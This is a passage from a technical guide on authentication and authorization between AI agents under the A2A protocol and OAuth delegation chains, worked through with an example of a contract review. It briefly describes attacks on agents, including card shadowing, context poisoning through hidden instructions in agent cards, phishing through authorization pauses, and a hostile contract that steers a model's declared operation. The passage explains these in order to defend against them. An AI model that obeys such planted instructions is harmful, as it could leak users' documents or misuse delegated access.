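  "signatures": [{"protected": "eyJhbGciOi...", "signature": "kX3v9TqL..."}]
}
```

The `securitySchemes` field describes the methods the agent supports, and `securityRequirements` lists what a caller needs. A skill, an ability the agent advertises, can have its own requirements. Here, any caller needs `contracts:review`, and amending a contract also requires `contracts:amend`.

In June 2026, the sample card in the A2A Protocol specification still used the old name `security` for the requirements field, which is named `securityRequirements` in the specification's list of card fields. Clients should ignore fields they don't recognise, so they may miss the requirements if a developer copies the sample without checking it.

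A card can declare five kinds of scheme:

| Scheme | What the card states | What the caller presents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key | The key's name and whether it goes in a header, a cookie or the web address | A fixed key |
| HTTP authentication | A registered method such as Basic or Bearer | A password or token in the `Authorization` header |
| OAuth 2.0 | The login and token addresses and the available scopes | An access token |
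| OpenID Connect | The address of the login provider's metadata | A token from that provider |
| Mutual TLS | An optional description | A client certificate when it connects |

An API key sent in a URL can leak into server logs, which is why MCP forbids sending tokens that way. Under OAuth, an agent's card can offer the authorization code, client credentials or device code flow. Version 1.0 of A2A still has fields for two older flows but marks them as deprecated.

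The public card doesn't have to list everything. If it sets `extendedAgentCard`, callers can authenticate and request a fuller version, which may include skills the firm offers only to clients. Leaving a skill off the public card doesn't protect it, so the agent still has to check who may use it.

The assistant supports OAuth, so Ana logs in at the law firm's page and agrees, and the assistant receives a token. A2A calls this step "out-of-band" because the protocol has no part in it. The assistant then sends its request:

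```http
POST /a2a/v1/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: review.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-301",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Review this contract and flag unusual terms."},
      {"raw": "<the PDF in base64>", "filename": "acme-2024.pdf",
       "mediaType": "application/pdf"}
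    ]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

The specialist must authenticate this request and every later one. If the token is a JWT, the specialist can run the same checks as the files server. It then creates a task and returns the task's identifier, `t-58c1`, which the assistant uses to ask for the result.

### What a card signature proves

The card determines where the assistant sends Ana's contract, so a false card is dangerous. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that Palo Alto Networks identified. In card shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or example prompts, where the calling agent's model will read them.

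An agent's operator can sign the card so that others can detect changes to it. The signing software removes the `signatures` field and most fields that have default values. It then puts the rest into a standard form, with fields sorted by name and no unnecessary spaces, so that the signer and verifier work on identical text. The signature's header identifies the algorithm and the key, and can include `jku`, a URL for downloading the public key.

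A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the holder of that key signed it. This is most useful when the card comes from a registry or a cache. If the assistant fetches the card directly from review.example over HTTPS, the connection already identifies the domain, so the signature helps mainly if someone has broken into the web server without obtaining the signing key.

It doesn't show whose key it is. An attacker can copy the law firm's card, replace the address, sign the result with a new key and set `jku` to their own site. If the assistant downloads the key from there, the signature is valid. The specification also allows a trusted key store, which avoids the problem. With the Python SDK, the developer supplies a function that finds the key, and that function can refuse unknown ones:

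```python
TRUSTED = {("key-1", "https://review.example/jwks.json"): review_public_key}

def known_key(kid, jku):
    return TRUSTED[(kid, jku)]        # an unknown key raises an error

verify = create_signature_verifier(key_provider=known_key,
                                   algorithms=["ES256"])
verify(card)
```

A card signed with the law firm's real key doesn't show that the firm is competent or will keep the contract confidential. Ghumare treats whether to trust the organisation behind the key as a separate decision. A signature also doesn't make the card's text safe for a model to read, because a hostile operator can sign hostile text. Signing is optional in A2A, and clients "should" verify a signature before trusting a card. Ghumare would put client-side verification ahead of any other security work on A2A.

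### What A2A requires and what it leaves open

A2A has fewer rules than MCP about credentials and more about tasks:

| Question | MCP, for remote servers with authorization | A2A 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which credential does the caller use? | An OAuth access token | Any scheme on the card |
| Must the receiver authenticate every request? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the token be for this receiver? | Yes, and the receiver must check | No rule |
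| May the receiver forward the caller's token? | No | No rule |
| Is PKCE compulsory? | Yes | Only if the agent requires it |
| Must the receiver check access to each task? | The published Tasks text omits this rule | Yes |

A2A 1.0 does not bind a token to one agent. Suppose Ana's company runs ten internal agents that accept tokens from the same login service without checking the audience. An attacker who takes over the travel agent can collect the tokens callers send it and use them at the payroll agent. The OAuth section of a card has no field for the audience a client should request. The client and agent can still add this protection themselves by having the client name the agent in the `resource` parameter and the agent check the token's `aud` claim, as in MCP.

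Mutual TLS prevents this kind of reuse even without an audience check, because the client's private key never leaves the client. A card could also declare DPoP, since the HTTP authentication scheme accepts any registered method, but both agents would have to support it.

Clients that follow the card automatically face a further risk. An attacker's card can combine the genuine login page of Ana's company with the attacker's own token address, which recreates the mix-up attack on MCP clients. A2A doesn't require the issuer checks that stop this attack in MCP, so a client should apply them itself or use only login services that an administrator has approved for each agent.

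#### The argument over leaving authorization open

The designers deliberately left these decisions to each agent. As Red Hat (2025) explains, A2A treats agents as standard enterprise applications. It puts their identity in the HTTP layer, where companies already have login services, gateways and certificates, so the messages don't need to contain it. An agent may also use any model or internal design, so the protocol can't specify which of its data or actions need protection. In the programme for AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026), two maintainers describe version 1.0 as a choice to "prioritise maturity over reinvention".

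AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication* objects that the protocol "deliberately omits built-in authorization" and that using it with broad OAuth scopes risks data leaks and agent impersonation. AuthZed sells authorization software, and it overstates the omission. A2A requires an authorization check on every operation but doesn't define the rules for that check. MCP also leaves each server to decide which user may open which file. The objection is stronger for token audience, because a common rule there would work for every agent that uses OAuth, whatever its data.

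Auth0, which worked with Google Cloud on A2A's authentication, raised two questions that this approach leaves to implementers: how a user consents when an agent acts for them, and how the receiving agent knows what that user may do. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this problem when they put three specialist agents behind A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they found that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, though they would choose it again.

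DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) makes a different criticism, that OAuth and API keys can't easily prove qualifications issued by an independent third party. Ana's company might want proof that the law firm holds a licence, which an access token doesn't supply. DSR Corporation proposes verifiable credentials, signed statements that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. A2A has an experimental extension that lets an agent request such proof from its caller during a task.

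### Access to tasks

The specialist's task contains Ana's contract and will contain the firm's advice, so knowing the task's identifier must not be enough to open it. A2A requires the agent to check access whenever someone reads, cancels or subscribes to a task, or sets up notifications for it. When a caller asks for a list of tasks, the agent must return only those the caller may see. The agent must check access before running any database query that could reveal whether a task exists.

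Suppose Ana's colleague Ben finds `t-58c1` in a log and requests it with his own valid token. The specialist should answer as it would for an invented identifier:

```http
HTTP/1.1 404 Not Found
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{"error": {
  "status": "NOT_FOUND",
  "code": 404,
  "message": "No task with this ID is available to you",
  "details": [{"reason": "TASK_NOT_FOUND",
               "domain": "a2a-protocol.org",
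               "@type": "type.googleapis.com/google.rpc.ErrorInfo"}]
}}
```

As with MCP tasks, a 403 would reveal to Ben that the task exists. The specification is slightly inconsistent, because it lists accessing another user's task as an example of a 403 error, but the same section forbids revealing that a resource exists to someone who may not access it. The 404 satisfies both that ban and the rule for missing tasks.

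A2A's rule is stronger than the published text of MCP's Tasks extension, which no longer includes an equivalent sentence. MCP's first proposal for tasks went further. According to Mindgard, it also covered rate limits and how long a server keeps results, and it required servers that couldn't tie tasks to callers to document that limitation.

Identifiers inside a message need the same check. A message can include a `contextId`, which groups tasks into one conversation, and `referenceTaskIds`, which point to earlier tasks. The specialist may load the earlier conversation into its model's context. If Ben sends an ordinary message with Ana's `contextId` and the specialist checks only his token, the model may answer him using her contract.

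These checks work only between callers that the specialist can tell apart. If the assistant used client credentials, all its users would look like the same client to the specialist. Ben could then list Ana's tasks through the assistant unless the assistant kept its own record of who started each one.

### Push notification credentials

A review may take hours, so the assistant can ask the specialist to call it back. If the assistant runs on a server that the specialist can reach, it registers a webhook, a web address that receives updates:

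```http
POST /a2a/v1/tasks/t-58c1/pushNotificationConfigs HTTP/1.1
Host: review.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...

{
  "url": "https://assistant.example/hooks/t-58c1",
  "authentication": {"scheme": "Bearer", "credentials": "wh-7Jq2mX..."}
}
```

This request involves two credentials that work in opposite directions. The token in the header identifies the assistant to the specialist. The value in the body is a secret that the assistant has invented, and the specialist must send it back with each notification:

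```http
POST /hooks/t-58c1 HTTP/1.1
Host: assistant.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
Authorization: Bearer wh-7Jq2mX...

{"statusUpdate": {"taskId": "t-58c1", "contextId": "c-20",
                  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"}}}
```

The assistant must verify the secret and should confirm that the task is one it started. Without these checks, anyone who discovers the address could send false results. Ghumare recommends a different secret for each registration, so that a leak at one agent doesn't expose the others. A developer should never use Ana's access token as the secret, because the specialist could then use the token at the service it was meant for.

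Webhook addresses also expose the specialist to the same SSRF risk that MCP clients face when they fetch metadata addresses, so the specification recommends rejecting private and local ones. Notifications can contain the task's results, so anyone allowed to register a webhook for Ana's task could receive the firm's advice without requesting the task itself.

A registration lasts until the task ends or someone deletes it. If an administrator revokes Ana's access while the review is running, the specialist may keep sending updates, because it doesn't need her token to send them. The agent should delete her registrations when her access ends.

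### Authorization in the middle of a task

An agent may not discover that it needs more authority until it has started work. Suppose the contract is missing its signature page. The specialist asks another A2A agent, a records agent at https://records.example, to fetch the page from Ana's account at the signing service, but the records agent has no token for that account.

Under A2A, it can pause its task by setting the state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, with a message that explains what it needs. An agent can use the same state to ask for a person's approval before it deletes something. The request reaches Ana as follows:

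1. The records agent pauses the task that the specialist gave it.
2. The specialist can't grant access to Ana's account, so it pauses its own task, `t-58c1`, and repeats the explanation.
3. The assistant sees the paused task and shows Ana the request.
4. Ana opens a page on the records agent's site and logs in at the signing service, which sends the records agent a token.
5. The records agent continues, the specialist receives the signature page, and the review resumes.

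In the third step, the assistant could receive this task:

```json
{
  "id": "t-58c1",
  "contextId": "c-20",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "m-977",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [{"text": "The records agent needs to read the signature page of acme-2024 in your account at sign.example. Connect it at https://records.example/connect?request=41c8"}]
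    }
  }
}
```

The records agent may continue as soon as it has the token, without waiting for another message from its caller. To avoid missing this, the client should keep a stream open, register a webhook or poll the task's state. If Ana refuses, the assistant sends a message to the paused task.

A2A doesn't define the format of the explanation. Docs.rs' *a2a-rust 0.1.0* describes a Rust library that uses fields for a login address, an authentication scheme and a list of scopes. An assistant that expects those fields won't find them in the free text above, and then has to show Ana a link from an agent that it has never contacted. An attacker could use this pause for phishing. The assistant should show the full address. The records agent has to check that the person who opens the link is the person whose task is waiting, as an MCP server must in URL-mode elicitation.

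#### Why the credential should stay outside the chain

Ana could instead give a token to the assistant, which would pass it through the specialist to the records agent. Every agent along the way could read and use the token. A message may also enter a task's history, where the token could remain long after the review. The specification therefore says that the requesting agent should receive the credential directly, over a secure channel such as HTTPS.

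If agents agree to pass a credential along the chain anyway, the A2A Protocol recommends binding it to the agent that requested it and encrypting it so that only that agent can read it. The protocol's older guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, was looser. It told clients to obtain the extra credential outside the protocol but allowed them to pass it to the agent that had paused.

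#### What the pause doesn't authorize

The `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` state only means that an agent is waiting, and the agent gains no permission by switching its task to that state and back. Ana's approval also shouldn't extend automatically to later requests. If the assistant next asks for the amended contract to be sent out for signature, the records agent can't assume that permission to read one page covers that request.

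Both rules are in section 7.6.4 of the specification, as quoted in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents. The section leaves it to the agent's implementation, the credential issuer, or an A2A extension to define what an approval means, how long it lasts, and how it is revoked.

It is unconfirmed whether any released version of A2A contains section 7.6.4. In June 2026, the 1.0 specification ended at section 7.6.3. AGNTCY called 7.6.4 a working draft on 25 August, although Ghumare, who read the specification on 17 August, cited the section's rules without calling it a draft. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list a 2 November release that still targets protocol 1.0.0, which suggests that no newer version had become standard by then but doesn't rule out a small update to 1.0.

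A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, so developers should check the specification there for the current text. They can follow the section in any case, because version 1.0 without it doesn't say what an approval covers, and an agent that assumes the narrowest meaning will comply with either text.

#### A gateway that puts the token in the message

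MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* shows a different approach. It is a rule for a gateway that stands in front of an agent, and it supports the older A2A version 0.3.0. The gateway looks for an extra access token inside the message:

```json
"parts": [{
  "kind": "data",
  "data": {"auth_credentials": {"accessToken": "eyJhbGciOi..."}}
}]
```

If the token is missing, the gateway replies on the agent's behalf that the task needs authorization, and includes the login address and scopes. The client gets a token and sends it in its next message. The gateway moves the token from the message to the `Authorization` header and forwards the request.

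With this approach, the client gets structured login details, the agent needs no login code, and the token stays out of the agent's message history. But any agent or proxy between the client and the gateway can read the token, an exposure that A2A 1.0 advises against. The policy also assumes that every request except one for the Agent Card needs the extra token. The authorization request therefore comes before the agent has begun work and can't show Ana which action she is approving.

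The gateway can store the token and reuse it for the same user. It identifies the user by the first claim it finds among `sub`, `email`, `azp` and the OAuth client identifier. The last two identify an application, so if the incoming token has neither `sub` nor `email`, everyone who uses the same assistant shares one stored token, and Ben's request could run with Ana's access. The same happens with a client credentials token whose `sub` names the assistant. An operator should use the cache only if every incoming token identifies a person.

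### Why a policy engine has little to check

The law firm might want a gateway or policy engine to decide which callers may amend contracts. This is straightforward for an MCP server, because each call names its tool and a rule can forbid `delete_file`. An A2A message has no field that names the skill. The assistant's request contains the text "Review this contract and flag unusual terms", and the specialist's model decides which skill to use.

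The card gives `amend-contract` its own scope, but the skill's name never appears in a request. A2A 1.0 suggests that agents may consider the "specific skills requested" when they authorize a call, but it gives callers no standard way to state them. Suppose Ana's token has only `contracts:review`, and the message asks the specialist to fix the payment terms and send the result to Acme. A gateway can check who is calling, which scopes the token has and whether the caller may use this task, but it would have to interpret the message to determine that the request needs `contracts:amend`.

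The firm therefore has to enforce the scope later, in the code that sends an amended contract. That code should check the caller's token before sending anything, regardless of the model's output. If the specialist uses MCP tools for its work, their servers can apply rules to the tool names, but only after the specialist has accepted the task and read the contract.

AGNTCY proposes that callers declare the operation in the message's metadata, through an A2A extension:

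```json
"metadata": {
  "https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
    "skillId": "review-contract",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "resources": ["contract:acme-2024"]
  }
}
```

No such extension existed in August 2026. It would let the specialist refuse a request for a forbidden skill as soon as the message arrived, and agents that didn't support it could ignore the field. AGNTCY adds that a declaration may only narrow what the caller is already allowed to do. If the specialist treated it as a permission, any caller could gain the right to amend by writing `amend-contract` in the field.

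The assistant could also falsely declare a review when the text asks for an amendment, either by mistake or because a hidden instruction in a contract influenced its model. The specialist would have to compare the declaration with the work it was about to do, so the check in front of the sending code is still necessary.

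## Passing a user's authority along a chain of agents

While reviewing Ana's contract with Acme, the law firm's specialist finds a reference to an older agreement, stored in the same folder on the files server. Suppose Ana's company lets the specialist read the folder directly instead of asking the assistant for each document. Ana has authorized the assistant, the assistant has engaged the specialist, and the specialist now calls the files server. The server needs to determine for whom the specialist is acting, which agents passed the request along, and what limits they set.

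If the specialist used its own client credentials, the files server could authenticate the law firm's program but would have no evidence that Ana wanted the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. The specialist may also not learn the purpose of the work, because it sees only the assistant's summary of Ana's request.

### Permissions that can only shrink

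To keep the example to one authorization server, suppose the law firm has registered the specialist at https://auth.example.com as `review-agent` and accepts tokens from there. At 09:00 Ana grants the assistant read and write access for 60 minutes:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
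  "scope": "files:read files:write"
}
```

If the assistant handed over this token, the specialist could change any of Ana's files until 10:00. At 09:20 the assistant therefore exchanges it for a token addressed to the specialist, which allows only reading in one folder and lasts 10 minutes:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://review.example",
  "iat": 1796116800,
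  "exp": 1796117400,
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "file_access",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.example.com"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "contracts/acme"
  }]
}
```

The `authorization_details` field comes from RFC 9396 and can describe a permission more precisely than a scope. The files server would refuse this token because its audience is the specialist. At 09:24 the specialist exchanges it for one that works there:

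```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "iat": 1796117040,
  "exp": 1796117400,
  "client_id": "review-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json" }
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "file_access",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.example.com"],
    "actions": ["read"],
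    "identifier": "contracts/acme"
  }]
}
```

This token lasts only six minutes because it can't outlive the one it came from. The authorization server applies two rules at every exchange:

```text
permissions(new token) ⊆ permissions(old token)
expiry(new token)      ≤ expiry(old token)
```

Suppose the specialist now wants to save its comments next to the contract and asks for write access as well:

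```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic <the specialist's client ID and secret>

grant_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Agrant-type%3Atoken-exchange
&subject_token=<the token from 09:20>
&subject_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com
&authorization_details=<read and write in contracts/acme>

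HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request
Content-Type: application/json

{"error": "invalid_authorization_details",
 "error_description": "Write access exceeds the presented token"}
```

If the specialist instead calls `save_file` with its read-only token, the files server returns a 403 error. An agent that needs more access can pause its A2A task and ask Ana for it.

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, leaves both rules to the operator's policy. Anyone buying an authorization server for this purpose should test that it rejects the request above.

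### What nested actor claims prove

In the last of these tokens, the outer `act` claim names the specialist as the current actor, and the `act` claim nested inside it names the assistant as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues say the files server may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when making its decision. They call earlier actors "informational only".

The restriction makes sense because the nested claims are weak evidence. The authorization server signs the token as a whole, but the assistant never signs a statement that it engaged the specialist. RFC 8693 also doesn't require the authorization server to check that the user's token and the actor's token belong to the same task.

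An attacker who controls a translation agent registered at the same authorization server could copy the 09:20 token from a log and present it with the translation agent's own token. If the authorization server checks only that both tokens are valid, it issues a token whose `act` claims falsely show the assistant passing work to the translation agent. The audience check from the single exchange prevents this, because the stolen token's audience is https://review.example, not the translation agent.

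An earlier actor's name must therefore never give a later actor more access. If the files server allowed writing whenever the assistant appeared anywhere in the chain, every agent the assistant engaged could write. The limits the assistant set have to be in the top-level claims, where the authorization server put them in the example. A company that wants to bar a certain agent from all chains should make the authorization server refuse the exchange.

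The nested claims are useful for audit but need corroboration. The files server can log the whole chain, and an investigator can compare it with the authorization server's records of the exchanges at 09:20 and 09:24. The minimum audit record in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. It also includes any later revocations and any risk assessment behind the decision. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what.

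Two drafts would make the chain verifiable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part of it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a `delegation_chain` claim with cryptographic evidence of each step.

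Dick Hardt, by contrast, removed the `act` chain from a new protocol called AAuth because it "served no reader" (Hardt, 2026, *AAuth Protocol*). The files server can already identify the specialist as the caller and has no relationship with the earlier agents, and the chain would reveal which other software Ana uses. In AAuth, a server that represents the user keeps the chain instead. This protects Ana's privacy, but an investigator at the files server has to depend on the records of the user's server.

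*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested the distinction between inherited authorization and authentication of the current request in an A2A workflow with a fixed number of hops. The researchers conclude that A2A needs delegation whose origin a receiver can verify, and explicit narrowing of the delegated authority. They didn't test agents that find new partners during the work, simultaneous replays of a token, or checks shared among several servers, all of which a busy deployment would face.

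### A new exchange at each hop

The worked example uses the most established method. The authorization server handles a request at every hop, can refuse to let the assistant delegate outside the company, and can stop issuing tokens as soon as an administrator blocks an agent. But it must be online for every exchange, and each agent must be a client it recognises.

If the specialist isn't registered at Ana's company, the exchange has to involve two authorization servers. For this, Kasselman and colleagues recommend identity and authorization chaining, the general form of the ID-JAG procedure. The specialist exchanges its current access token, rather than an ID token, for a signed grant at the law firm's authorization server. It then exchanges the grant at https://auth.example.com for a token for the files server.

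The company's authorization server must trust the law firm's server to report Ana's identity and limits correctly. If the law firm's server could put any permission in the grant, a mistake by that server could turn read access into write access. The company should therefore compare the grant with its own record of what Ana allowed, or set a fixed maximum on the permissions the law firm can receive.

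### Transaction tokens

The files server may consist of several small services: one that receives tool calls, one that searches and one that converts documents. If all of them receive the specialist's access token, the token can end up in more logs and crash dumps, and anyone who steals it can use it for a different request.

In the draft standard that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the first service exchanges the access token for a transaction token, a short-lived token for use inside the system. It contains the user's identity, the details of this one request and a unique identifier. A thief who copies the transaction token for reading `contracts/acme/framework.pdf` can't use it as an access token or change the file name.

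These tokens are for services within one trust domain, such as the company's own data centre. The files server can't send one to the law firm, but a service can exchange one for an ordinary access token when it has to call a service outside the domain.

### Detailed authorization requests

RFC 9396 defines no delegation method, but any of the other approaches can carry its permission descriptions. The authorization server and the files server must both support the type `file_access` and use the same rule for whether "contracts/acme" includes subfolders.

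That is easy for one company's API, but Hardt argues that agreement becomes "combinatorially explosive across arbitrary services", because every service defines its own types and an agent may discover a service only while it is working. This objection is strong for an agent that moves between unrelated services. It matters less here, because the company defines the type once and the law firm only has to repeat it.

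### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With some tokens, the assistant can add the restriction itself, without contacting the authorization server. Google researchers introduced one such design, macaroons, in 2014. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature made with HMAC, a hash function that requires a secret key. Ana's could look like this after the assistant has narrowed it:

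```text
identifier   grant 7c2e for ana-4821
caveat 1     actions: read, write; expires 10:00
caveat 2     actions: read; folder: contracts/acme; expires 09:30
signature    s2

s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)     K is the server's secret key
s1 = HMAC(s0, caveat 1)       the assistant receives s1
s2 = HMAC(s1, caveat 2)       the specialist receives only s2
```

The assistant uses `s1` as the key to add caveat 2 and passes on the resulting signature, `s2`, but not `s1`. The specialist can add further caveats in the same way, but it can't remove caveat 2 without `s1`, which it can't compute from `s2`. The files server recomputes the signatures from `K` and checks the request against every caveat, so a request to write fails on caveat 2.

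Every service that verifies a macaroon needs the secret key, and anyone with the key can create new macaroons, so macaroons are awkward to use between companies. Biscuit, a later design, uses public keys instead. Each block of restrictions contains the public key for the next block, and the holder passes on only the newest private key. The restrictions are rules written in a logic language called Datalog. The files server can verify the whole token with the issuer's public key.

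Offline narrowing takes control away from the authorization server, because the assistant could give a narrowed token to any agent without the server knowing which agents had one. A plain macaroon also doesn't show who added a caveat. Two research systems add identities and rules about who may delegate.

#### AIP and AGENTCAP

*AIP* (2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses a signed JWT for a single hop and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The researchers measured its cost in working MCP and multi-agent systems:

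| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of the token per delegation | 340 to 380 bytes |
| Time to verify a chain of five | Less than 1 ms |
| Added time for an MCP call over HTTP | 0.22 ms |
| Added time in a multi-agent system with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms, or 0.086% of the total |
| Attack attempts rejected | All 600 |

Five delegations add less than 2 kilobytes, and the multi-agent run took about 2.7 seconds in total, so overhead is not a serious argument against this design. Two of the attack categories, exceeding the permitted chain length and evading the audit record, failed only because of the chained tokens. The 600 rejections are evidence that the checks work against the attacks the designers anticipated, but not that the tokens would stop a hostile contract from making the specialist misuse access it legitimately holds.

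*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter system. Each agent signs what it passes on, and a rule must allow delegation between the sender's and receiver's agent types, up to a maximum depth. The receiver checks the chain from the newest token back to the original, looking for revocation at every hop and never relying on an earlier result. An administrator could revoke the assistant's authority and immediately stop the specialist too, but the receiver needs current revocation data, so it loses some of the benefit of working offline.

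### Tokens bound to a task

The 09:24 token allows the specialist to read the folder for any purpose until it expires. A task-bound token would also tie the access to this review. AGNTCY has published an illustration of such a token, which none of its products issues yet. Adapted to Ana's review, its main claims would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "exp": 1796117400,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<hash of the specialist's public key>" },
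  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "t-58c1", "contextId": "c-20" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "file_access",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.example.com"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "contracts/acme"
  }]
}
```

The `cnf` claim binds the token to the specialist's key, as DPoP does. The task identifier is harder to enforce, because the files server takes no part in the A2A task and isn't notified when it ends. Someone has to revoke the token when the task ends, or its lifetime has to be short. AGNTCY points out that a server can check the action, the resource and the task identifier, but can't check a call against the user's objective, which is free text.

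*SentinelAgent* (2026) tries to include the user's objective in the delegation token. The token describes the user's intent both as text and as a vector of numbers that software can compare with a later request. It also contains the sender, receiver, permitted actions, policy rules, expiry time, signature and a hash of the previous token. In a valid chain, the first sender is a human user, each receiver is the next sender, and every hash matches. These conditions show that the chain is unbroken, but they don't prevent the assistant from passing on more authority than it received, so the system also needs the narrowing rule. Comparing intent can produce wrong answers, so it is more useful as an additional alarm than as a replacement for fixed permissions.

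#### One authorization for a group of agents

In *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a leading agent obtain access for its whole team. If Ana's assistant engages three specialists, it makes one request instead of three. In the static version, the assistant chooses the team before making the request, and the token lists each agent with the services and scopes it may use. The files server must check that its own address and the calling agent appear in the same entry of the token. If it checks only that its address appears somewhere in the token, an agent that may use only the calendar could read files.

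In the dynamic version, the token specifies the task and the assistant's public key. The assistant then signs a credential for each specialist it chooses, and the specialist presents the token and the credential. The assistant can add specialists while it works, but the authorization server no longer approves each one.

An optional mode adds a limit for the group. If Ana allows a total of 100 reads, the authorization server could give two specialists tokens for 60 and 40 reads. Neither could exceed its share or use write access, which the group doesn't have. Song and colleagues' design also lets the assistant revoke one member's token or the whole group's when the work is done.

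### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What the authorization server has to do | Use across companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New exchange at each hop | Answer every request and enforce narrowing | Yes, if the companies' servers trust each other |
| Transaction tokens | Issue a token for each request inside the system | Only after an exchange for an ordinary token |
| Detailed authorization requests | Understand each permission type | Yes, if both companies use the same types |
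| Macaroons | Issue the first token and share its secret key with each verifier | Poor, because of the shared key |
| Biscuit | Issue the first token and publish a public key | Yes, if the receiver trusts the key and understands the rules |
| Task-bound tokens | Record the task and end access when it ends | No agreed format yet |

A company can combine several of these approaches. Ana's company could use an exchange between companies, describe the folder with `authorization_details`, and use transaction tokens inside the files server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that recent proposals agree on preserving the chain, narrowing access at each hop, binding access to a task, and producing audit evidence. It treats this agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources, which is fair because there have been so few independent tests.

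### The IETF drafts

The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and several groups were using the name AIP for different proposals. Fletcher called for a more capable way to represent delegation than `sub` and `act`. A chair said the group would prioritize existing work and wanted to see people who intended to deploy a proposal.

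Among the other entries, Kumar (2026) uses token exchange to delegate narrower authority, and *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) adds claims for the task and the delegation chain. The table is current as of early December 2026, and the expiry dates apply to the revisions shown.

| Draft | Revision | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kasselman and colleagues | 6 July | Apply existing standards to agents | Adopted by the WIMSE working group and replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims |
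| Hardt | 25 September | New protocol, AAuth | Individual proposal, expires 29 March 2027 |
| Song and colleagues | June | Authorization for a group of agents | Individual proposal, expires 31 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | 15 June | Verifiable actor chains | Individual proposal, expires 17 December 2026 |
| Kumar | August | Narrowed token exchange | Individual proposal, expires 3 March 2027 |
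| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | 18 May | Audit of delegation | Expired 19 November 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | March | `delegation_chain` claim | Expired 18 September 2026 |
| Cruz | 2 February | Task and delegation claims | Expired 6 August 2026 |

Only the profile of existing standards is backed by a working group, WIMSE, which develops ways for programs, which it calls workloads, to identify themselves across systems. The IETF has also published proposed charter text for the OAuth working group that lists delegation to automated agents working across several administrative domains.

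### Whether agents need a new protocol

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload that should have one stable identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a key, and should use OAuth to obtain access. They warn that many projects are reinventing existing mechanisms, which risks creating incompatible systems. Under their draft, the language model must not be given any credentials, and clicking "Allow" in the assistant doesn't authorize access to a protected resource unless the authorization server issues a matching grant. They acknowledge that the existing method for asking a user for approval on another device doesn't fit well when an agent needs that approval halfway through its work.

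Hardt thinks OAuth has the wrong foundation for agents. In AAuth, every running agent has its own identifier and key and signs each request. A person server, chosen by the user, handles consent and can keep a record of the work. If Ana's assistant and the law firm's specialist both used AAuth, the specialist would reach the files server as follows:

1. The assistant calls the specialist with a token addressed to the specialist.
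2. The specialist sends that token to Ana's person server as evidence, in a request signed with its own key. It receives a token that identifies Ana to the files server.
3. The specialist presents the new token at the files server, which returns a signed description of the access it requires.
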